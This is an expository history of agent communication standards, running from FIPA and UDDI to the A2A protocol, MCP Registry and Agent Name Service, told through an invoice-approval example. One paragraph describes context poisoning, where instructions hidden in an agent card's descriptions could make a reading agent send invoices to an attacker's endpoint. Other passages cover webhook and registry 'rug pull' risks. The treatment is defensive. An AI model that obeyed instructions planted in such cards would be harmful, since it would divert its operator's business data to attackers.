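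The argument over semantics outlasted FIPA's independent existence. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, including Singh, Fornara and Colombetti, 2013) still treated the formal study of meaning as what set the field apart from ordinary distributed computing. Labrou, Finin and Peng had complained much earlier that the debate was crowding out practical problems. In everyday practice, developers largely avoided the question. FIPA warned them that using its language without a fixed protocol was "an extremely ambitious undertaking", and agents typically sent `inform` because programmers had written code to send it.

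### Agentcities

The largest attempt to connect FIPA platforms across organisations was Agentcities, which the European Commission helped to fund. *The Agentcities Network Architecture* (Willmott, Somacher and Constantinescu, 2002) says its aim was for agents to combine services by themselves to meet the goals of users and businesses. Any researcher or developer could connect a platform. *Agent Communication Semantics for Open Environments* (Willmott, Dale and Charlton) reports that more than 100 organisations in 20 countries were taking part in related projects in the first half of 2002. The network had 40 registered platforms, of which 30 ran regularly.

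Agentcities used a central directory to keep track of which platforms were running, rather than relying on FIPA's method of forwarding a search from one directory to the next. A global directory agent regularly queried the local directory on each of those platforms and compiled the results into one list of agents, and a similar list covered services. If Acme's platform had joined, the supplier could have searched everything in one place without setting a depth limit. However, the search depended on a central service, and its copies could be out of date between rounds of queries. The central list also could not be more reliable than the local ones, which were as open to impostors as before.

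Finding an agent was the easier part. Agentcities had to choose a formalism for each level of a conversation:

| Level | Choice for the first agents | In Acme's case |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | DAML+OIL, a language for defining classes of things | what counts as an invoice |
| Content | FIPA-SL or KIF, two logical notations | approve invoice 2041 |
| Message | FIPA ACL | `request` |
| Conversation | sequence diagrams | request, then agreement or refusal, then result |
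| Context | none prescribed | whether Acme has a contract with the supplier |

Separate teams were writing descriptions for these levels and had not yet combined them into one framework. The project had evaluated five bases for the content language alone, and participants still disagreed about whether DAML+OIL suited the functions and predicates that logical languages need. Willmott and colleagues also listed faults in FIPA's own material. Protocols and individual performatives often gave the same message different meanings, the material did not cover messages to groups, and the full version of FIPA-SL led to reasoning problems that no computer could solve in practice.

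Agentcities showed that dozens of independently run platforms could stay online and appear in a common directory, but not that agents of unrelated firms could do business. Up to 2002 most of the work had gone into infrastructure, and the teams had only begun to build services that would make serious use of the message language. Willmott and colleagues expected communication at first to be "fragmented, inconsistent" and to need considerable human help.

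### UDDI, the public directory for web services

Meanwhile, large software companies were trying something similar without agents. In September 2000, Ariba, IBM and Microsoft announced Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI), a standard for directories of web services. A web service is a program that other programs call over the web, at the time usually by sending messages in XML, a text format for structured data. IBM and Microsoft, and later SAP and NTT Communications, ran a free public directory, the UDDI Business Registry. A company registered with one operator, and the others copied the entry.

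An entry's white pages gave the company's name and contacts, its yellow pages classified the company by industry, product and region, and its green pages gave the service's endpoint and the technical specifications it followed. Acme could have listed invoice approval there, and a supplier could have looked it up by company name or category.

UDDI handled changes of address well because each entry had a key that did not depend on the service's location. The supplier's software could store the endpoint and, if a call failed, use the key to fetch the current one. Acme could therefore switch cloud providers without telling anyone but the registry. Verification was weaker, because an account with an operator was enough to publish an entry and did not prove that its holder spoke for Acme. Version 3 of the standard, which the industry body OASIS approved in 2005, let publishers sign their entries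 and use keys based on domain names.

The operators shut the public registry down in January 2006, when it held more than 50,000 entries. Microsoft, IBM and SAP said that they had set it up to prove that the specifications were robust and worked across vendors, and that it had done so. That may well have been their purpose, but if many firms had been using the registry to find partners, somebody would probably have had a commercial reason to keep it running. The keys became useless when the registry closed, because only the registry could turn them into addresses. UDDI survived for a time in private directories, where companies listed their services for their own staff and partners.

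### Why FIPA's standards faded

In June 2005, FIPA became a standards committee of the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association. The network of FIPA platforms never grew into commercial infrastructure. Observers have offered several explanations, some better supported than others.

The lack of shared vocabularies is the explanation with the best direct support. FIPA could standardise the word `request`, but Acme and its supplier still had to agree on what `approve-invoice` meant and which details it required. Agentcities ran into this problem even with willing participants and public funding. Its difficulties show that the obstacle was real in 2002, though firms might not have adopted FIPA even with shared vocabularies.

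There is also good evidence that demand was weak, though the reason is less clear. Willmott and colleagues found that even the best-known frameworks, including FIPA's, were not widely adopted in research or industry. UDDI did not last as a public service either, despite backing from much larger companies. Companies may have mostly bought from firms they already knew, with whom they could exchange addresses by email or in a contract. Or they may have wanted to find new partners but not trusted unverified listings. The histories of FIPA and UDDI are consistent with both explanations.

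The cost argument is plausible but harder to document. Full reasoning over FIPA-SL was impractical, and Willmott and colleagues granted that the complete set of layers would be "unnecessary and burdensome" for many simple applications. However, JADE was free and hid most of the complexity, so the expense would have been in designing and maintaining the services and vocabularies. Published cost figures for comparable FIPA and non-FIPA projects would help settle this, but people who make the argument usually cite none.

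The web's success probably contributed to FIPA's decline too. Developers could call another company's program over HTTP, the web's protocol, with tools they already had, while using FIPA's standards meant running a separate kind of platform. But the timing alone does not show that the web displaced FIPA, and UDDI's closure shows that using web technology was not enough to make a public directory succeed.

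Wooldridge predicted that software engineers would probably not accept a language without a practical test of conformance. FIPA's decline fits this prediction, but the lack of a test was probably not the main cause. Web protocols spread even though they had no formal account of what a program believes when it sends a message, and A2A's messages can be free text that a language model interprets.

The later designs dropped the logic of belief and most of the effort to define vocabularies in advance. They kept FIPA's more modest parts: a structured description of what an agent offers, a separate wrapper around the content, identifiers that tie messages into one conversation, and explicit ways to refuse a task or report that it failed.

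## 2025–2026: The Agent2Agent protocol

Google published A2A in April 2025, almost twenty years after FIPA became an IEEE committee. By then language models could act on requests in ordinary English, so two firms' agents could exchange a first message without a formal content language. A2A also runs over existing web protocols, so a company can use it without a separate agent platform.

In June 2025 Google donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow were the founding members. That August, IBM merged its competing design, the Agent Communication Protocol, into A2A. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 and the protocol moved into the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026)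 presents the move as protection against control by a single vendor. The move changed less than this suggests, because the Linux Foundation also directs the new foundation.

The Agentic AI Foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, such as a database. A2A connects an agent to another agent, which does the work in its own way and may use MCP to reach its own tools.

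Version 1.0 was the first stable version, and programs written for version 0.3 could not read its messages. For example, the task state `working` became `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. The official JavaScript library did not reach 1.0 until 22 July 2026, so both versions were in use for much of the year.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), published the same month, reports over 100 technology companies. Neither figure measures how many agents exchange work across company lines, since a firm can support the standard without running any agents. IBM, Microsoft and SAP are among the supporters, and all three helped run UDDI's public directory until it closed.

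### Acme's agent card

For Acme's agent, a version 1.0 agent card could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Acme Invoice Approver",
  "description": "Checks supplier invoices against Acme's purchase orders.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agents.acme.example/a2a/rpc",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0",
      "tenant": "approver"
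    },
    {
      "url": "https://agents.acme.example/a2a/rest",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0",
      "tenant": "approver"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "acmeLogin": {
      "oauth2SecurityScheme": {
        "flows": {
          "clientCredentials": {
            "tokenUrl": "https://login.acme.example/token",
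            "scopes": { "invoices.submit": "Submit invoices" }
          }
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "approve-invoice",
      "name": "Invoice approval",
      "description": "Approves or rejects invoices of up to EUR 10,000.",
      "tags": ["invoices", "accounts payable"],
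      "examples": ["Please approve invoice 2041 for EUR 6,000."]
    }
  ]
}
```

Every field here except `securitySchemes` is mandatory under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. Within the fields, `tenant` and the skill's `examples` are optional.

The name and description are text for people and language models to read. FIPA wanted an agent's name to be globally unique, but A2A doesn't require this, so anyone can publish a card called "Acme Invoice Approver". A client can identify the real one only by where it found the card, or by Acme's signature if there is one. An optional `provider` field gives the operator's name and website, but without a signature this is an unverified claim, like FIPA's `:ownership Acme`.

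The version is the agent's, not the protocol's. To follow the advice in specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, Acme would raise the version whenever it changed a skill's identifier, an endpoint's URL or a capability.

A card must include the capabilities field, but each item in it is optional. Acme's card declares that clients can follow a task live (`streaming`) and have updates sent to an address they choose (`pushNotifications`). If a client requests a feature that the card does not declare, the server must return an error.

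The input and output modes list the file formats the agent accepts and returns, as standard labels such as `application/pdf`. Individual skills can override them.

A skill has an identifier, a name, a description and tags, and can include sample requests. It serves the same purpose as FIPA's service description, but the €10,000 limit that FIPA would have stored as a property is now written as part of a sentence.

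Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed card with only the name, description, interfaces, version and skills. A client that received the trimmed card would still need the full one to learn how to log in.

### Endpoints, bindings and tenants

The `supportedInterfaces` field lists the agent's endpoints in order of preference, much like the addresses in a FIPA agent identifier. A card in version 0.3 had one main `url`, but the list in version 1.0 lets Acme offer the same agent in several technical forms, which A2A calls bindings.

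| Binding | How a request travels | How a client sends a message | Where Ghumare recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `JSONRPC` | as JSON text that contains the operation's name, all to one URL | `SendMessage` | when many different clients must connect |
| `GRPC` | as compact binary data | `SendMessage` | between machines in one cluster |
| `HTTP+JSON` | as JSON text, to a separate URL for each operation | `POST /message:send` | when developers want to test by hand |

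These recommendations come from *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's (2026) guide. All of an agent's bindings must support the same operations and give equivalent results, so the choice of binding affects convenience and speed but not what the agent can do. Developers can define further bindings and identify them by a URI.

Each entry also gives the protocol version the endpoint uses. Acme could list the same URL twice, once for 1.0 and once for 0.3, to serve suppliers that have not upgraded.

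The `tenant` value can identify which agent a message is for when several share one endpoint, as when Acme runs its invoice agent and a returns agent behind the same URL. The client copies the value from the card into every request without interpreting it. A2A does not define the value's format, so a hosting company could also use it to separate different customers' agents.

If Acme moves the agent to new machines, it can update these URLs without changing the rest of the card, as long as the card stays where clients look for it.

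The Agent2Agent specification gives two names to the list of logins that a client must use. Its field table calls the list `securityRequirements`, but the sample card a few pages later calls it `security`. Clients should ignore fields they do not recognise, so a client built from the table could miss the login requirement in a card modelled on the sample. Acme's server would then refuse the client's first request, so the mismatch would be inconvenient but would not cause a security breach.

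### One delegation, step by step

Suppose the supplier knows Acme's domain, and its agent has an invoice for €6,000 to submit. The agent requests `https://acme.example/.well-known/agent-card.json` and receives the card above. Acme can let the agent reuse its copy for a set time, say 24 hours. After that, the agent asks whether the card has changed and downloads it again only if it has. If Acme changes an endpoint just after the agent fetches the card, the agent might use the old endpoint for a day.

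Next the agent chooses the first listed interface that it supports, so if it can use both JSON-RPC and HTTP+JSON, it picks JSON-RPC. An agent that supported only gRPC would find no match and could not continue.

The supplier's software then logs in. A2A relies on the login methods that web services already use instead of defining its own. These are API keys, passwords or tokens in the web request, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and certificates on both sides. Acme's card specifies an OAuth 2.0 method in which the software sends an identifier and a secret to `login.acme.example` and receives an access token, a temporary pass that it attaches to each request.

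The specification does not define how the supplier gets the identifier and secret. Somebody at Acme has to register the supplier, or Acme has to build a sign-up process. A firm unknown to Acme can therefore read what Acme's agent does, but usually cannot use the agent until the two firms have had some other contact.

Some agents offer clients that have logged in a longer card, which includes skills the public version leaves out. Acme could use one to show certain skills only to established suppliers.

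The supplier's agent can now send its message:

```
POST /a2a/rpc HTTP/1.1
Host: agents.acme.example
Content-Type: application/json
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "tenant": "approver",
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-2041-a",
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "parts": [
        { "text": "Please approve the attached invoice 2041." },
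        { "url": "https://files.supplier.example/2041.pdf",
          "mediaType": "application/pdf" }
      ]
    },
    "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true }
  }
}
```

The header gives the protocol version. If the header were missing, Acme's server would default to 0.3. `ROLE_USER` marks a message from the client, even when the client is a program. Each part of the message holds exactly one of four things: text, the bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. A FIPA message would begin with `request`, but here only the word "please" and the meaning of the sentence show that the message is a request.

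Acme's agent can answer a simple question with a single message. For anything longer, it creates a task, which is a record with an identifier, a state and eventually a result. The server always generates the task identifier, whereas in FIPA's suggested scheme the sender created the conversation identifier. A second identifier, the context, groups tasks from the same conversation.

### The states of a task

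The task then moves through some of these states, whose full names begin with `TASK_STATE_`:

| State | Meaning | In Acme's case |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | the agent has acknowledged the task | the invoice has arrived |
| `WORKING` | the agent is processing it | it is comparing the invoice with the order |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | the agent needs more information | the order number is missing |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | the agent needs a permission or credential | it cannot open the supplier's delivery records |
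| `COMPLETED` | the agent has finished | the decision is ready |
| `FAILED` | the task ended with an error | Acme's order database crashed |
| `CANCELED` | the task ended before completion | the supplier withdrew the invoice |
| `REJECTED` | the agent declined the task | the invoice is above €10,000 |

A ninth value, `UNSPECIFIED`, means the state is unknown. The last four states in the table are final, and a task in one of them accepts no more messages.

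A naive program could misread two of these states. If Acme's agent examines the invoice and decides not to pay it, the task is `COMPLETED`, because the agent did what the supplier asked. `REJECTED` would mean that the agent had declined to examine the invoice. The supplier's software has to read the result as well as the state to learn whether Acme will pay.

If the invoice lacks an order number, Acme's agent changes the task to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and requests the number in an attached message. The supplier's agent replies with the number and the same task identifier, and the task returns to `WORKING`. The agents can repeat this as often as necessary.

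When the work is done, the task contains an artifact, A2A's term for an output such as a document or data. Acme's artifact might hold the invoice number, the decision and the payment date as JSON. Agents should put results in artifacts, not messages, because a client that loses its connection may miss a message permanently. If the supplier disputes the decision, it starts a new task in the same context and refers to the old task by its identifier.

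### Permissions and long waits

A task in the `AUTH_REQUIRED` state is waiting for a permission or credential. Suppose Acme's agent tries to check the supplier's delivery records before it approves the invoice, but has no access to them. It pauses the task and explains what it needs. The supplier's agent can refuse, negotiate, or arrange for someone to grant access. If the supplier's agent is working on a task for another agent, it can pause that task too and pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide.

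Any password or token should go straight to Acme's agent over a separate secure channel. If it passed back through the chain of agents, each one could read it unless it was encrypted for Acme's agent alone. According to Ghumare, the pause does not itself grant any permission, and an agent must not assume that permission given during one pause covers later messages on the same task.

*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an agent collaboration project that Cisco started, points out that the A2A specification does not define what a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The supplier might mean to let Acme's agent see one delivery record, but the token it issues could open all of them for a year. A2A has no field for stating these limits, so the two firms have to settle them through their own access systems.

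Other delays come from people. If Acme's finance manager has to approve the invoice and is away for three days, the supplier's agent needs a way to wait. It can poll, asking for the task's state at intervals, which at one request every ten minutes makes 432 requests in three days. It can also keep a connection open and receive each change as it happens, although few connections last three days. If the agent reconnects, it first receives the task's current state, but it may have missed messages while disconnected.

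The third option is a webhook, a URL at which the supplier receives notifications. The supplier's agent gives Acme the URL and a secret, and Acme's server sends an update there, with the secret, whenever the state changes. Acme has to attempt delivery at least once and may deliver the same update twice, so the supplier's software must handle duplicates. Webhooks also create a risk for Acme, because an outsider chooses the address that Acme's server calls. A hostile client could supply an address inside Acme's network and so reach machines closed to the public. Under the specification, agents should therefore refuse private and local addresses.

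The specification contradicts itself on whether a client has to wait at all. Its description of the send operation requires the server to return immediately, but its description of the operation's settings requires the server to wait, by default, until the task ends or pauses for input or authorisation. A client can avoid this conflict by setting `returnImmediately` to true, as in the message above.

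Ghumare warns that the official Python library's samples keep tasks in the server's memory, so a restart erases them, and that real services need a database. Version 1.0 added an operation that lists tasks, so a client that loses a task's identifier can now find the task again. The server must list only the tasks that the logged-in client may see.

### Opaque agents and free-text skills

A2A treats the agent on the other side as opaque. The supplier's agent sees the card, the task's states and the result, but not the language model, instructions, memory, tools or plan of Acme's agent. This suits Acme, because fraudsters could exploit its rules for flagging suspicious invoices. It also makes the protocol practical, because agents built with different toolkits can work together if neither depends on the other's internals.

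A2A's states also avoid FIPA's uncheckable claims about what an agent believes. `COMPLETED` means Acme's server reports the work as finished. The supplier can check that it received this report, but not how the agent reached its decision or whether it looked at the purchase order.

Describing skills in free text removes the need for exactly matching words, which was FIPA's worst practical problem. A language model that reads "Approves or rejects invoices of up to EUR 10,000" can connect it with a request to "get this bill signed off", even if the two companies have never agreed on a vocabulary. It can also work out that a bill for EUR 6,000 is below the limit.

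A2A is less precise than FIPA's standards. Acme's description leaves unclear whether the limit includes tax or whether a credit note counts as an invoice, and two models may interpret it differently. A2A attaches no formal meaning to skills, so, as Ghumare notes, matching a task to an agent requires either a call to a model or a routing table maintained by hand. FIPA's `accept-proposal` marked the moment of agreement in a way any program could detect. In A2A, if the supplier's agent collects insurance quotes and replies "that looks good", the insurer's agent has to judge whether it has a contract.

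Companies can recover some precision by agreement. A client can attach a schema, a formal description of the fields it wants in the answer, and both sides can exchange structured data instead of prose. They can also define an extension, a set of extra fields identified by a URI, and an agent's card can declare that clients must support it. But the companies then have to write a shared vocabulary, which was the step that held up Agentcities.

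Free text also allows attacks, because the supplier's software normally puts the card's descriptions and sample requests into its language model's prompt. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, for example to send all invoices to the attacker's endpoint. Ghumare reports that the security firm Palo Alto Networks calls this context poisoning. A FIPA directory entry could contain lies, but software that only compared strings would not have followed instructions hidden in it.

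The Linux Foundation's April 2026 announcement says A2A provides "a common semantic model". In the same announcement, Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls A2A the "syntactic layer" and expects others to build richer semantics on top. Muscariello's description fits the specification better, because the specification defines tasks in detail but doesn't define, for example, what it means to approve an invoice.

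### How a client gets the card

Everything so far assumed that the supplier could fetch the card. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways to get one.

The well-known path suits public agents, but the client needs a domain, which the guide assumes it knows or finds by other means. Even the right company's domain may not be enough, because the specification places the card on the domain of the agent's server. If Acme publishes its card only at `agents.acme.example`, a supplier that tries `acme.example` finds nothing, and A2A has no rule for getting from the second domain to the first. Clients written from early documentation can also miss the card, because the file was called `agent.json` until version 0.3 renamed it in July 2025.

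A curated registry suits companies and marketplaces. Operators submit their cards to the registry, and clients search it by skill, tag or provider. Of the three methods, only this one would help a supplier look for any firm that insures freight to Norway. But A2A does not define how to query a registry, so the supplier's developers have to write separate code for each one. The earlier guide, A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery*, described a standard interface as possible future work, and the current guide still leaves it for the future. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's roadmap included consolidating registry efforts.

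With direct configuration, a developer puts the card or its URL into the client's settings. This is the simplest method and works well for two firms that already trade, but when the card's details change, someone has to update the settings by hand. FIPA had left platforms' addresses to be maintained by hand in much the same way, but it had at least defined how to search a directory.

The well-known path also returns only a single card. If Acme runs separate agents for invoices, returns and deliveries on `agents.acme.example`, it could describe all three as skills of one agent or give each its own subdomain. The `tenant` value does not solve the problem, because a client learns it only from a card it has already found.

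An existing web standard offers another way. It reserves the path `/.well-known/api-catalog` for a list of links to the programming interfaces that an organisation offers. Acme could use it to list its agents' cards:

```json
{
  "linkset": [
    {
      "anchor": "https://agents.acme.example/.well-known/api-catalog",
      "item": [
        { "href": "https://agents.acme.example/cards/invoices.json" },
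        { "href": "https://agents.acme.example/cards/returns.json" },
        { "href": "https://agents.acme.example/cards/deliveries.json" }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

*AI Open Discovery via API Catalog*, by ognis1205, a contributor to the related open-source project AI Card, proposed this for sites that host several A2A agents and MCP servers. specification.website likewise recommends linking a site's card from its catalogue. A2A's discovery guide does not mention the catalogue, so Acme cannot count on clients to look there. Clients must also already know the host to find the catalogue, as they must to find the card.

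### Eon's agents in production

Most published accounts of A2A come from people who promote it. One of the more candid is *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, written in August 2026 by Rachel Neriya Schifter of Eon, a cloud data company. Schifter describes the protocol's faults at some length, although the Agentic AI Foundation, which published the article, hosts A2A.

Eon built an assistant called Buzz that answers employees' questions from a company's cloud inventory, customer records, support desk and call transcripts. A central agent picks a specialist for each question. About twenty specialists run inside one program, connected by ordinary function calls. Two agents had to run elsewhere. One held credentials for live systems that Buzz should not have, and the other managed Eon's definitions of business data and had its own release schedule. Any agent that a customer's administrator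 might add also had to run elsewhere, because it would be built by people Eon did not know.

Eon could have written custom connections for the first two, but for the third it needed a contract that neither side had written for the other, so it chose A2A. Schifter found the agent card the most useful part of the protocol. An administrator enters a URL and credentials, Buzz fetches the card, and the central agent relies on the card's descriptions and sample questions to decide when to use the new specialist. Eon added a switch that lets an administrator make an agent available by name without letting Buzz choose it automatically. It also checks every URL it receives, for the same reason that Acme should check webhook addresses.

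The first gap was that an A2A message has no standard field for the person on whose behalf an agent is asking, although A2A authenticates the calling agent and a client can log in with a particular person's token. In Eon's data, "active customer" can mean different things to different teams, so the correct answer depends on who is asking. Eon put the user's identity into the context identifier, in the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`, and the receiving agent extracted it. The answers were then limited by that person's access rights.

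The bigger gap was provenance, the record of where an answer came from. Schifter's example is the answer "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week", which a colleague cannot check without knowing which data and definitions it is based on. Eon wrote its own extension to send this context with the text. Anyone else who wants to use such an extension must already know it, because there is no registry for looking up what an extension's URI means.

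Three more problems then reached users in production. Schifter concluded that A2A "added failure modes rather than removing them", but would choose it again because Eon can now update its agents separately and customers can add their own.

This is one company's experience, and Eon was still using version 0.3. Upgrading to version 1.0 would not close the identity gap, because that version has no field for the asker either. Version 1.0 also discourages clients from inventing context identifiers unless they know how the server will treat them. Eon knew this because it had written both agents. A customer's own agent would receive the same identifier as a meaningless string, unless its developers had learned and adopted Eon's format.

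## 2025–2026: Registries and peer-to-peer directories for language-model agents

A2A does not define how to search a registry, which a supplier looking for any freight insurer would need to do. Since May 2025, several groups have designed registries for agents, and the project behind MCP has opened a public catalogue of the tools that agents use. The designs differ in what they store, who may write to them, how queries run and whom the person searching must trust.

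### The MCP Registry

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Acme could offer invoice approval this way as well as running an A2A agent. Model Context Protocol (2025), the project that maintains MCP, launched the official MCP registry as a preview in September 2025. The registry's backers include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft. It was still a preview in November 2026, and its maintainers warned that they might reset the data.

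The registry stores a short file for each server with its name, a description, and either the address of a running copy or where to download the software. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the code stays in existing package libraries such as npm.

Anyone may publish an entry, but only under a name they have shown they control. A developer who logs in through GitHub as alice can use names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. A company can instead put a public key in a DNS record for its domain, or in a file on its website at `/.well-known/mcp-registry-auth`, and sign its login with the matching private key. Acme, which owns `acme.example`, could then publish `example.acme/invoice-approver`, where the domain is written in reverse. To publish under Acme's name, a fraudster would need access to its DNS, website or private key, whereas on a FIPA platform they could take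 the name by registering it first.

Queries go through a public web interface. The maintainers expect marketplaces and other registries to copy the entries, perhaps once an hour, and add ratings or security checks. They do not expect agents to use the interface directly. The project has published its query interface so that other registries can offer the same one, and software written for one registry should then work with another.

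The name check does not cover the server's code, and the maintainers leave security scanning to the package libraries and marketplaces. Under Model Context Protocol's *Moderation policy*, they remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers.

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 MCP servers and 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51% had changed their description, packages or endpoints. In 370 cases the endpoint had moved to a different host while the name stayed the same, and MCP does not notify clients that have already installed the server of the change.

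When Acme switches cloud providers, it needs to keep its name in the registry while changing the address. Kraishan, however, treats such a change as the closest visible sign of a "rug pull", in which a harmless server turns hostile once people rely on it. The supplier cannot tell the two apart from the registry's data, because both appear as a new URL under an old name. It can infer only that whoever made the change had the publisher's login. It also cannot see whether the tools changed, because the registry does not record their definitions.

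Servers that had changed but kept the same identifiers had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. This evidence is limited because Kraishan's scanner looks for suspicious patterns in code, and only 56% of the findings checked by hand were real problems. Larger programs also triggered more findings, which may partly explain the link.

Kraishan found that 2,548 servers, about 12% of the registry, pointed to a code repository that no longer existed. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports an attempt to run randomly chosen servers, in which the most common reason for excluding one was that it never started. It also describes a study by Bharti, in which the descriptions of only 8.6% of 19,099 servers were rewritten over 89 days.

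Servers can also disappear quickly. Of 464 working MCP servers that *Exposed by Design* (2026) found on the open internet, 193 were unreachable about three days later. Many seem to have been temporary deployments on shared hosting, and a company's production service would probably last longer.

### The Agent Name Service

The MCP Registry borrows its names from GitHub and DNS. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, proposed a new kind of name for agents that would also describe what the agent does. Under their May 2025 design, Acme's agent might be:

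```
a2a://approver.invoiceApproval.Acme.v1.0.0.eu
```

| Part | Here | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | `a2a` | Acme adopts a different protocol |
| Agent identifier | `approver` | Acme renames the agent |
| Capability | `invoiceApproval` | the agent's main job changes |
| Provider | `Acme` | Acme renames itself or sells the agent |
| Version | `1.0.0` | Acme releases an update |
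| Extension (optional) | `eu` | Acme changes how it deploys the agent |

The name does not include a host, so it stays the same when the agent moves to a new cloud provider. Nearly any other change to the agent can alter the name. A supplier that stored the name above would have an outdated one after the agent's first update, although it can ask for a range of versions when it looks the agent up.

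The provider is also a plain word, not a domain, so two companies called Acme would both want the same one. Huang and colleagues recommend registering these words with a governance authority similar to ICANN, which coordinates domain names, but somebody would have to create and fund that authority.

To register, Acme's software sends a registration authority a description of the agent and a request for a certificate. The authority checks Acme's identity under its own rules, possibly with a human reviewer, and a certificate authority then issues a certificate that links the agent's public key to its name. The registry stores the description and the certificate. Acme has to renew before the registration or certificate expires, and the authority can revoke the certificate if, for example, someone steals the agent's private key.

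The supplier's agent sends the name of Acme's agent to the Agent Name Service. The service finds the record, verifies the registry's signature on it, checks that the agent's certificate comes from a trusted authority and returns the endpoint. A supplier that simply accepts the answer is trusting the service to have done these checks. The query starts from a name, so it does not help much in finding an unknown insurer.

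The design had some unresolved problems. The registration form required three-part version numbers, but the proposal's example ended in `v2.1.hipaa`. In the version Huang and colleagues wrote for the IETF, the form also required a finished certificate, which the applicant would receive only after submitting the form.

### What the second version changed

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the scheme around domain names. Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names. The new agent names are shorter, as in `ans://v1.0.0.approver.acme.example`, and do not include the protocol, capability or provider. No new authority has to allocate the word "Acme", because DNS already determines who holds acme.example. The draft is an individual proposal, not an IETF standard, with a stated expiry date of 15 October 2026.

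The registration authority now checks domain control automatically. Acme then uses two certificates. One is an ordinary public certificate that covers `approver.acme.example` and stays the same across versions. The other covers the full name, including the version. Public certificate authorities are not allowed to issue the second kind, so a private authority issues it, and a supplier must install that authority's root certificate before it can check the certificate.

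Courtney and colleagues also added a transparency log, a list that the operator can only add to. The software combines the hashes of all entries into a single root hash, which the operator signs. To prove that an entry is in the list, the operator sends a chain of hashes, which the supplier's software uses to recompute the root. With n entries, the chain has about log₂ n hashes, or about 20 for a million entries. If the operator later altered an old entry, the root would no longer match the one it had signed.

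The log is meant to catch an agent that passes a security audit and then quietly switches to a different model. Any change to Acme's agent requires a new version number, a new certificate and a new log entry, so the supplier can see that the audit covered 1.0.0 and that 1.1.0 is running now. This works only if Acme declares the change, because the scheme's monitors compare Acme's DNS records and published description with the log but do not inspect the running program. Courtney and colleagues list such inspection as future work.

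The other motivating case is a fraudster with a look-alike domain, which the basic scheme does little to stop. The authority will register an agent for whoever holds acme-invoices.example, and that agent could pass all three levels of verification: a valid certificate, a matching fingerprint in DNS and an entry in the log. Optional extras such as a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for a registered company, would help, but the supplier would have to insist on one and check that it belonged to the right Acme.

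The second version also moved search out of the registry. The authority publishes its log entries, and independent services can build competing search indexes from them.

### The AGNTCY directory

The designs described so far need someone to run the registry. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a directory that instead spreads its index across the participants, using a Kademlia-type distributed hash table. Rodriguez's 2026 agent:// proposal also uses Kademlia, but with different keys.

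Acme writes a record of its agent's skills, business domains, features and endpoints, and stores it in the kind of registry that developers already use for packaged software. The record's identifier is the SHA-256 hash of its contents. The skills come from a fixed tree, with entries such as `nlp.summarization.abstractive`. The directory does not index free-text tags because they would make search less predictable.

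Suppose the tree contains the invented skill `finance.invoices.approval` and Acme's record lists it. A search runs as follows:

1. The supplier's software hashes the skill's name and looks up that key in the hash table, which returns the hash of an index file.
2. It downloads the index, which lists the hashes of every record with that skill, say 40 of them.
3. The supplier wants only agents for manufacturing firms, so the software fetches the index for that domain as well, say 300 records, and keeps the six hashes that are in both lists.
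4. It looks up each of the six in the hash table, which returns the hosts that hold a copy.
5. It downloads Acme's record from one of these hosts, recomputes the hash and discards the record if the two differ.
6. It reads Acme's endpoint from the record and sends its invoice there.

Every query must include a skill, which keeps the lists short. Step 5 means the supplier does not have to trust the hosts, since altering the record would change its hash. But the hash does not show who wrote the record, and anyone can publish a record under Acme's name. To sign a record, which is optional, a publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company account, and receives a short-lived certificate. A public log then records the signature.

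If the software cannot find the index for a domain or a feature, it drops that condition and searches without it, which could mislead a careful supplier. Muscariello and colleagues give an example search for agents with the feature `eval.safety.v1-pass`. If the lookup for that feature failed, the results could include agents that had never passed the safety evaluation.

The hash is useful to an auditor but works poorly as a name for an agent whose address changes. If Acme changes its endpoint, it has to publish a new record with a new hash. A contract that cites the old hash will always identify the exact record Acme originally published, but it will not lead to the agent's new address. Muscariello and colleagues leave lasting names to other systems, such as NANDA.

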